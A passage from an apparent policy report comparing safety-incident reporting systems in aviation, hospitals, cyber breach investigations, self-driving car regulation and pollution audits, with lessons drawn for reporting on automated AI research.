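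The evidence from aviation and hospitals points more to punishment than to mandatory reporting itself as the reason people stop speaking openly. Some researchers suspect that the requirement to report is the problem. *Pharmacist-Initiated Medication Error-Reporting and Monitoring Programme in a Developing Country Scenario*, for example, warns that mandatory reporting could push hospital staff into hiding errors, but it does not test the idea.

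### A near miss that one airline kept to itself

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for telling everyone else.

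The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and got almost nothing from it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces the failure partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, after which people in aviation believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data they gave it. The FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, so a pilot who reported her own violation to the agency could have her licence suspended.

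The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA does aviation research but has no power over pilots' licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did.

The form has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which a NASA analyst can use to call the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything in the account that could identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask who filed a report, and NASA no longer has the reporter's name once it returns the strip.

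FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the safe harbour. The agency will not use a report to NASA as evidence in an enforcement case. If it learns of the violation in another way, such as from radar, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that she is unfit to fly.
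- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names still attached. It sends both kinds to the FAA. It also sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

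Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. That month it sent 36 hazard alerts to organisations that could fix the problems. In 1979 an alert led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in the rain.

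These numbers show that people use the system, but not what share of mistakes gets reported. The waiver gives pilots a strong reason to file within ten days if they suspect that radar caught their error, but pilots whose errors nobody noticed gain nothing from it and report only because they want others to know. NASA also accepts that nobody can count the accidents its reports have prevented.

### Denmark makes reporting compulsory

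The American system is voluntary, so it can't show what happens when a government compels people to report their own mistakes. Denmark tried this in 2001. The previous year, the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association had explained on prime-time television why his members were reluctant to report, and members of parliament asked the association to make its case. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains that under the old, voluntary system, the press could obtain pilots' reports on request, and filing a report did not protect a pilot from prosecution.

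The new law made it illegal not to report, but it also banned the authorities from disclosing a report or prosecuting people on the basis of what they had reported. Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) adds that a controller has to report within 72 hours to get this protection. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol.

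| | Year before | First year after |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic controllers | 15 | 980 |
| Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other | 15 | 40 to 50 |

The total rose 65-fold, but most of the increase came from kinds of event that controllers had not reported before. Reports of aircraft getting too close, the most comparable category, roughly tripled. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%. Many of the new reports described situations where an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway in use, and the authorities acted on them.

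Nobody knows how many such events went unreported in either year, so the figures can't show how complete the reports became. Denmark also changed the duty to report, the secrecy and the immunity on the same day. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, also briefed its controllers, let them report from any computer and hired six investigators and recording specialists, who told each reporter what they had found. Any of these changes could have raised the number of reports, and no comparison group got only some of them.

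Still, the result suggests that compulsion alone does not silence people. Often only the controller knows about a minor lapse, so the authorities could not easily have enforced the duty to report it. Yet controllers reported hundreds of events they could probably have kept to themselves.

### Breach investigations that leave no report

When hackers break into a company's systems, the company usually hires outside investigators to find out how the hackers got in. If customers later sue, their lawyers can demand the company's documents through a process called discovery. But attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for an expected lawsuit. Either protection can cover an investigator's findings if the investigator was helping a lawyer. Many companies therefore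 call a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires and directs the investigators.

Courts do not always accept this arrangement. In 2019 a thief took the personal data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The bank and its law firm hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report described which defences had failed and what to repair. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been much different without a lawsuit. The court noted that Capital One had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had shared the report with technical and management staff.

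A company therefore weakens its claim to secrecy when it uses the report to show staff what went wrong, as a security team would want. In 2021 another court refused both kinds of protection to a report on a breach at the law firm Clark Hill. According to Alston & Bird (2021), the court found that Clark Hill had wanted security expertise, not legal advice. Other rulings have granted protection. Akin Gump reports that a court protected a separate analysis of the Capital One breach by the accounting firm PwC, because the bank's general counsel had commissioned it for legal purposes. Companies cannot be sure which reports they will have to hand over.

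In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) examined how lawyers respond to that uncertainty. They and a colleague interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, mostly lawyers, investigators and insurers. Of the 23 breach lawyers they asked about written final reports, none always encouraged one, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One lawyer got written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, but went without them in at least 75% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to record "all the screw ups".

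Lawyers who did allow a report often edited it. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether he could write that a server was vulnerable. Several lawyers kept recommendations out of reports. If an investigator listed nine improvements and the company made only three, a later victim could point to the other six as proof of negligence.

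The worst breaches would be the least documented, because reports on them would add the most to damages if customers obtained them. Suppose a written report is worth $200,000 to a company in faster repairs but would add $2 million to the damages if customers obtained it. If the company's lawyer puts the chance of that at 5%, the expected cost is $100,000 and the report is worth writing. If a court ruling raises the chance to 30%, the expected cost is $600,000 and the company won't write it. A company with good security might risk only $300,000 in extra damages, so at 30% its expected cost is $90,000 and it would still write the report.

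The interviews fit this pattern. Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the victim's security had been strong, and less willing when it had been very poor or when they expected a lawsuit. A regulator or insurer who collected the reports that were written would therefore get a sample skewed toward victims with strong security, even if every report were accurate.

People in the industry disagree about how much harm this does. Many lawyers thought investigators could explain their advice aloud. Investigators replied that staff leave, that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses to block, and that a security manager needs a document to win a bigger budget. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper based on the same interviews, reports that one of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. One regulator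 told the researchers they had mostly stopped asking for such reports.

The researchers did not measure whether companies without reports later had more breaches, and they caution that participants had a reason not to blame their own profession. The evidence that lawyers suppress written findings is much stronger, because many lawyers described doing it themselves. Law firms still recommend routing investigations through counsel. Greenberg Traurig's 2026 advisory *Cyber Incident Response* suggests a three-party contract to help keep the findings privileged.

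But the interviews also suggest that a lack of legal protection discourages written records mainly when a lawsuit is likely. Companies commission security tests before any breach occurs, and courts rarely protect the results. Lawyers sometimes toned down the test reports or left them as drafts, but most interviewees thought that companies ran the tests anyway. Preventing an attack has a large benefit, and any particular test is unlikely to feature in a lawsuit.

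### Compulsion, publicity and punishment

No government has tested these factors one at a time, but some cases differ in ways that make them useful to compare. Hospitals also provide examples where staff face blame whether or not they have to report.

| | Reporters have protection | Reporters risk punishment, blame or lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | US aviation: more than 10,000 reports in most months | Danish air traffic control before 2001: 15 reports in a year. Indonesian hospitals: under-reporting. US breach investigations: often no written report |
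| **Compulsory** | Danish air traffic control after 2001: 980 reports in a year. Danish hospitals: high reporting, half of it by doctors | Croatian hospitals: 17 serious events in a year |

In Denmark, where hospital reporting is compulsory and the law protects doctors who report, doctors file half of the reports, according to *Increasing the options for reducing adverse events*. In Australia, doctors filed at most 10%, even at the best sites. These shares partly depend on how much nurses report, but doctors probably have more to fear from admitting a mistake.

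Croatian hospitals have a legal duty to report too. *Culture of Blame* found that only 49 of 63 hospitals filed full reports in 2014, and that the national total for the most serious kinds of event was 17. That total is implausibly low for a whole country. The study attributes the underreporting to staff's fear of blame, but it assumes that link rather than testing it.

Making reporting voluntary does not necessarily remove the fear of punishment. In *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia*, hospital managers named punishment as one reason that staff did not report under a voluntary system, and an official wanted to make reporting compulsory. In *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, staff in three English ambulance services described a similar fear in the past and said that reporting had improved as they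 came to feel that their employers supported them.

The table compares countries and professions that differ in many other ways, and its counts cover different events. Even within one country, a compulsory system may look weak because it handles harder cases. Japanese hospitals, for instance, report mostly minor events to their own voluntary systems, while the compulsory national system covers deaths that could lead to lawsuits, as *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* points out.

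Britain and New Zealand offer a closer comparison, because both compel people in aviation to report. Britain's regulator promises not to prosecute unpremeditated breaches that it learns about only from a report, unless they amount to gross negligence. Paylor (2007), in *Safety Culture*, found that people in the industry mostly agreed that the British system worked well. New Zealand's law also limits the use of reports in prosecutions, but it makes an exception for "unnecessary danger", and other sections make carelessness an offence. The New Zealand regulator itself believes this makes many people hesitate to report. This evidence is only opinion, but it suggests that the threat of punishment affects openness more than the duty to report does.

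The effects of publicity and punishment are hard to separate in Denmark's case, because it ended press access to pilots' reports on the same day that it granted immunity. New York's report cards on heart surgeons are better evidence that publicity can do damage without a legal penalty. The state did not fine surgeons for high death rates, yet many became reluctant to treat risky patients. But the harm seems to come from naming people. NASA publishes reports without names, Danish law requires the regulator to publish anonymous statistics twice a year, and people in both countries kept reporting.

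The worry about compulsion may still be partly right, because someone who has to fill in a form may come to think that anything it omits is not worth mentioning. The Danish figures can't rule this out, because they cover only reports filed under the duty, not what controllers volunteered beyond it.

### Whether immunity shelters wrongdoing

Under the original American rules, one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident from discipline, including people who had not reported anything. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, called this "blanket immunity" and said it kept the agency from enforcing its rules. Pilots' groups fought his plan to abolish it, and he settled for a compromise.

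The usual reply is that a safe harbour can exclude serious or deliberate acts. From the start, the American rules excluded crimes and accidents and let the FAA punish recklessness if it had other evidence. Today the waiver covers only the person who filed the report. The number of reports still grew about tenfold by 1997, so people evidently did not need blanket immunity to report, although some of the growth may reflect more air traffic.

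James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, thought that a promise of "no blame" went too far because some people repeatedly and knowingly take risks. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's report, he estimated that only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events are culpable. On that estimate, a regulator could promise not to punish the great majority of these actions and still punish the culpable ones.

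The difficulty is that people have to know before they report whether they will be protected. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board denied a pilot the waiver because his conduct, although not deliberate, was not "inadvertent" either. Alaska Airlines promised its staff that they would generally not be disciplined for errors they reported, but it made an exception for a "series of errors" that showed a general lack of care. It defined a series as more than one error. Each exception makes it easier to punish someone who deserves it, but also gives honest people another reason to hesitate before reporting.

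Schwarcz and colleagues propose a different approach for data breaches. The law would keep investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer had hired them, but companies would have to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis. A company could write a frank report for its own staff without having to give it to people suing the company, and could not avoid disclosure by writing nothing. Woods and colleagues point out that confidentiality alone would make it harder for customers to win damages from companies that mishandled their data, which is why confidentiality has to be combined with the duty to disclose.

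California's SB 53 contains only part of that bargain. It exempts the state's copy of a developer's risk summary from public records law, but this does not by itself stop someone who sues the developer from demanding the assessment behind the summary. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a developer to discuss the worst findings aloud rather than in writing, as many breach lawyers advise their clients.

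## Self-driving car reports: what counts as an event, and who must report it

A company can keep events out of its reports by deciding that they don't count, or by arguing that the reporting rule doesn't apply to it. Companies testing self-driving cars have done both. Their reports are the closest precedent for reports on automated AI research, because they showed governments how far a machine had replaced a person. California collected one measure of this for more than a decade before dropping it in April 2026.

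### Disengagement reports

In 2014 California began requiring companies that tested autonomous cars on public roads to report each "disengagement" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), along with the miles driven. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) quotes the legal definition, under which a disengagement occurred when a car left autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to "take immediate manual control". The DMV published the reports every year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

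The companies had to judge whether safety had required a takeover. When a car hesitates at a crossing, the driver may take over to prevent a crash or just to avoid holding up the people behind. The DMV didn't set categories for the causes of takeovers, so researchers made up their own, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021).

Companies' published figures show how much these judgements could matter. Reporting years run from December to November.

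| Company and period | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2018 | 79,745 | 69,510 | 1.1 |
| Apple, July to November 2018, "important" ones only | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |
| Baidu, 2018 | 18,093 | 88 | 206 |
| Baidu, 2019 | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo, 2019 | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 |
| Waymo, 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |

Apple at first counted every takeover, including those its drivers made as a precaution. In July 2018 it began counting only the takeovers it considered important, and its cars suddenly appeared to drive about 2,000 miles between disengagements.

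Baidu's miles per disengagement rose 88-fold in a year. Its software may have become much better, but the company could also have chosen easier roads or told its drivers to wait longer before taking over, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. The rate is also based on only six disengagements, so the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) also gives Waymo's figure for 2020, which more than doubled from the year before, while Waymo drove less than half as far.

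Even the regulator, California's DMV, was inconsistent about what the old rule covered. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including "precautionary or routine interventions", but the legal definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety.

### How a safer car can report a worse rate

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. On any given kind of road, a driver has to take over Company A's car half as often as Company B's. But Company A tests mostly on city streets, and Company B mostly on highways.

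| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| City disengagements | 80 (one per 1,000 miles) | 20 (one per 500 miles) |
| Highway miles | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Highway disengagements | 1 (one per 20,000 miles) | 9 (one per 10,000 miles) |
| All disengagements | 81 | 29 |
| Reported rate | One per 1,235 miles | One per 3,448 miles |

Company A has the better car but reports a rate almost three times worse. If each company had split its miles evenly between the two kinds of road, Company A would have had about 53 disengagements and Company B 105. An outsider would need to know the miles driven on each kind of road to make that correction, but California's reports did not record them, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. The paper also notes that testing a new component can change the rate, so a company that used public roads to find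 faults would look worse than one that used them to demonstrate a finished system.

A company could also improve its disengagement rate by making its tests more dangerous. If it told drivers to wait a few seconds longer before taking over, it would report fewer disengagements but run a higher risk of a crash. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues more generally that treating the rate as a measure of safety is potentially dangerous, because it rewards companies for improving the rate.

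Companies in the industry agreed. In early 2020 Kyle Vogt, a founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use, and Waymo said the figure gave little useful insight. Both companies had among the best rates, at about one disengagement per 10,000 miles over the previous two years according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). They therefore had no poor ranking to excuse, but they did stand to gain from having less to report.

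### Staying outside the rule

The car industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale from the engineering society SAE. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to watch the road at all times. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. California's testing rules applied to autonomous cars, and a Level 2 car didn't count as one.

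In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that the cars weren't autonomous because they needed a person to monitor them. California's DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which had no reporting rule like California's. California's reports would not have covered the miles the cars drove there. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says the reports also left out testing on private tracks and in simulation.

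Tesla used the driver assistance category for longer. For 2019 it reported 12.2 autonomous miles in California, all from a demonstration. The next year it began letting customers use its "Full Self-Driving" software on city streets, and told the DMV that this was a Level 2 system because drivers had to supervise it. By the end of 2022 hundreds of thousands of customers had access to it, and Tesla did not have to report when they took over from the software. The classification was defensible, since drivers did have to supervise, but it meant that California's figures left out many more cars than they covered.

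California has since made such arguments harder to win. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can decide whether a car is autonomous based on the maker's own demonstrations, other regulators' reports and news coverage. A company that shows investors a car driving itself may therefore have trouble convincing the state that the car only has driver assistance.

### The federal crash reporting order

In *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) instead required named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or Level 2 driver-assistance system was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

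Crashes are easier to define than disengagements. NHTSA counts any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. It also counts a crash between other road users if the automated car allegedly contributed to it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the definition is meant to leave companies few judgement calls.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment came within two months. The second gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes and revised the meaning of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third took effect in June 2025. The table takes the original triggers from *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023) and the current terms from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General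 Order 2021-01* (2025).

| | Original order, 2021 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes to report, Levels 3 to 5 | Any with injury or property damage | Any serious crash; lesser ones if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Crashes to report, Level 2 | Serious crashes only | Serious crashes only, no longer including those where a vehicle was just towed away |
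| Deadline for serious crashes | One day, with an update after ten | Five days |
| Deadline for lesser crashes | Monthly | Monthly |
| Several companies involved | Each reports | Usually one reports |

"Serious" crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies that fail to report fully and truthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million.

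A company can still report fewer crashes by classifying its system as Level 2, but it can't avoid the order entirely. NHTSA also counts a prototype as an automated system if the company intends it to become one, whether or not a safety driver is on board. Uber's argument would have failed under this rule. Some companies nonetheless misclassified Level 2 systems as automated, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

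Companies have to report only the crashes they learn about. A carmaker whose cars transmit data as soon as an airbag inflates will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Suppose two carmakers' Level 2 systems are each involved in 100 serious crashes. If one carmaker hears of 95 and the other of 40, the better-informed carmaker appears more than twice as dangerous. A company that has reported a crash must report any new facts it learns, but it doesn't have to look for them.

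The public sees less than NHTSA does. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla had the accounts of its first robotaxi crashes in 2025 withheld, so readers could see that a crash had happened and what the car had hit, but not Tesla's explanation.

The largest gap in the reports is mileage, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to say how many cars they run or how far those cars travel. A company with 50 crashes in 50 million miles has a tenth of the crash rate of one with 10 crashes in a million miles, but it looks five times worse in the federal data. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) concludes that researchers can't calculate or compare crash rates from these data. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for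 Waymo, make the same complaint.

### What researchers learned from the crash files

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled the federal files on automated systems from 2021 to 2026, which contained 3,773 filings. Keeping only the latest version of each report left 3,336. Removing crashes in parking lots and those where the system was not verifiably on left 3,031, and merging reports about the same crash left 2,668 crashes.

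Jang avoided the need for mileage data by comparing the kinds of crashes driverless cars had with those in a national sample of crashes reported to police from 2021 to 2024. Crashes in which one car turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes under most of his definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. These findings are useful for understanding how the cars drive, but they don't show how often the cars crash.

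Even this comparison required many corrections to the data. Waymo recorded the driver of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise recorded a remote operator, so a search for crashes with the driver listed as "none" would return 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity, because companies tow their own cars when the software can't resume driving. The files contain 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

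Companies write the accounts of their own crashes, and they leave out details. At least 46% of the written accounts didn't mention police when another part of the form named a police agency. At least 18% of the accounts of crashes in which an airbag inflated didn't mention the airbag. Jang used an AI model to read the accounts, and its answers seemed to reflect the companies' point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

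Researchers can calculate crash rates for companies that choose to publish their mileage, chiefly Waymo. Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues, which found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police than human drivers in the same places and years. This is strong evidence about Waymo but not about companies that keep their mileage private, and a company with a poor record has less reason to publish. Lin and colleagues note that even a company with good data would need hundreds of millions of miles to prove a difference in the rarest and worst crashes.

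### What Cruise left out in October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to a later investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. Cruise's representatives didn't mention the dragging at the meetings. They tried to play the full video without explaining it, but a bad internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, so readers would have thought the crash ended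 when the car first stopped.

The DMV said it had seen only the footage up to that first stop. It learned about the rest from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers.

In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, then accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel had earlier found no proof that staff meant to mislead anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

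The federal order required Cruise to describe the crash, but Cruise chose where to end its description and left out part of what happened. Officials discovered the omission because they could compare the company's account with a recording, and because more than one agency was asking about the crash.

### The rules in 2026

California approved its new rules on 28 April 2026 and gave companies 120 days to prepare for the new reports. The DMV said that disengagement reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights", and replaced them with several measures:

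- When a test driver is on board, the company reports each month the times the driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably.
- When no driver is on board, it reports each time the car becomes immobilized.
- It reports hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
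- It reports the miles its test cars drive in autonomous mode each month.

Companies must also send the DMV their federal reports on crashes in California. If NHTSA withdraws its order, they will have to keep reporting to the state on the same terms.

The industry had asked for the first of these measures, which still gives companies some discretion over what to report. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car is about to turn into a cyclist's path. If every sensor and program was working as designed, the company could argue that the car made a poor decision but didn't malfunction, and leave the event out. The braking measure leaves less room for argument because the car's instruments record how hard it brakes. However, a company could improve its figure by tuning its cars to brake just below the limit, even when a harder stop would be safer.

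The new mileage reports fill part of the gap in the federal data. But according to the DMV's explanation, companies must report only their total miles under each type of permit. Unless they also break those miles down by type of road, Company A will still look worse than Company B.

The DMV also gained the power to restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling the company's cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Companies now have more to lose from a bad report than when disengagements mainly affected their reputations.

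NHTSA is keeping its order in the 2025 form, which runs until April 2028, and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked it to require companies to report standardised mileage. NHTSA declined in May 2026 because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects, not for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can request mileage when it investigates a company. It also rejected calls for independent verification, saying this would delay the reports. It said it already checks them against police reports, news stories and complaints. It expects about 9,600 reports a year, far fewer than FinCEN receives from banks.

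### Automation levels and missing denominators in AI research

The AL0 to AL5 scale for AI research resembles the SAE levels and could be gamed in the same way. If new duties began at AL5, a developer could keep one engineer to approve its agents' work and call all of it AL4, much as Tesla's software stayed at Level 2 because drivers supervised it. The federal crash order suggests that requiring some reporting at lower levels too would partly solve this, because a lower classification would then reduce the duty without ending it. Developers could also move the work, as Uber did. Moving a research project to another state or country may be easier than moving a fleet of cars, since the engineers and the computers don't have to be in the same place.

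Reports on how often people step in to correct AI agents would have the same problems as disengagement reports. A developer that gave its agents the hardest research would record more corrections than one that gave them routine coding, and a developer that told its engineers to interfere less would record fewer. To interpret counts of corrections or AI incidents, a regulator would need to know how much work the agents did and what kind.

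## Pollution audits and automatic monitors: checking what is reported

NHTSA rejected independent verification of crash reports partly because it would delay the reports. Pollution regulators have used outside checks for decades, and researchers have tested those checks by measuring the pollution again. They found that checks can fail when a company pays the checker, when officials control the instrument, or when polluters know the date of the check.

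### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules allowed the board to decertify an auditor for a false report and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

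Working with the board, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
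- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced "back-checks", typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also did back-checks at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two groups at that point.

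| | Plants chose their auditors | Researchers assigned auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

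"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of particulate readings (soot and dust) above the limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who wanted only to please the client would have had no reason to hide those plants, so it seems that many auditors wrote down a passing number to avoid the cost of measuring.

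The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, survey teams took samples at 408 plants and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30.

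Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the board rarely threatened or imposed severe penalties for small violations, so slightly dirty plants had little to fear from an honest auditor. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. The average reduction also depends heavily on a few extreme plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

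### Which parts of the new system mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every plant in the new system got all three from the start. The three measures probably depend on one another. A plant that still chose its own auditor could shop for a lenient one even if the fee were flat, and an auditor who faced no back-checks could take a higher fee and invent the readings as before.

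The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus began a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while the other plants showed no such jump. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also worked by themselves. After an audit firm had seen a back-check at one plant under the old system, its other reports from plants under that system became more accurate.

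The researchers could rule out that the new system had better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more violations at the plants assigned to them under the new one. The payment and checking arrangements mattered more than which firms did the work.

The White House told AI developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Developers that choose and pay their own auditors will be in much the same position as Gujarat's plants under the old system. Random assignment would be harder in AI, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier AI company, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to draw from. Each auditor would also need time to learn how the company works, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. An assigned auditor would also need a right to see and publish evidence, which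 METR had to settle with Anthropic by agreement.

### Whether the gains lasted

According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted the idea in 2015, when the board issued new guidelines that required random assignment of auditors. This shows the reform was practical, but not that auditors stayed honest. The experiment covered only two years, and its researchers warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

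India extended part of the system to the whole country in August 2025. The Environment Audit Rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) call for random assignment and bar auditors from having other business with the companies they audit. But they leave fees to later guidelines and include audits that companies commission among an auditor's jobs. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can still hire auditors to check their own compliance. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so even an honest audit may not lead to any action.

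### China's automatic monitors

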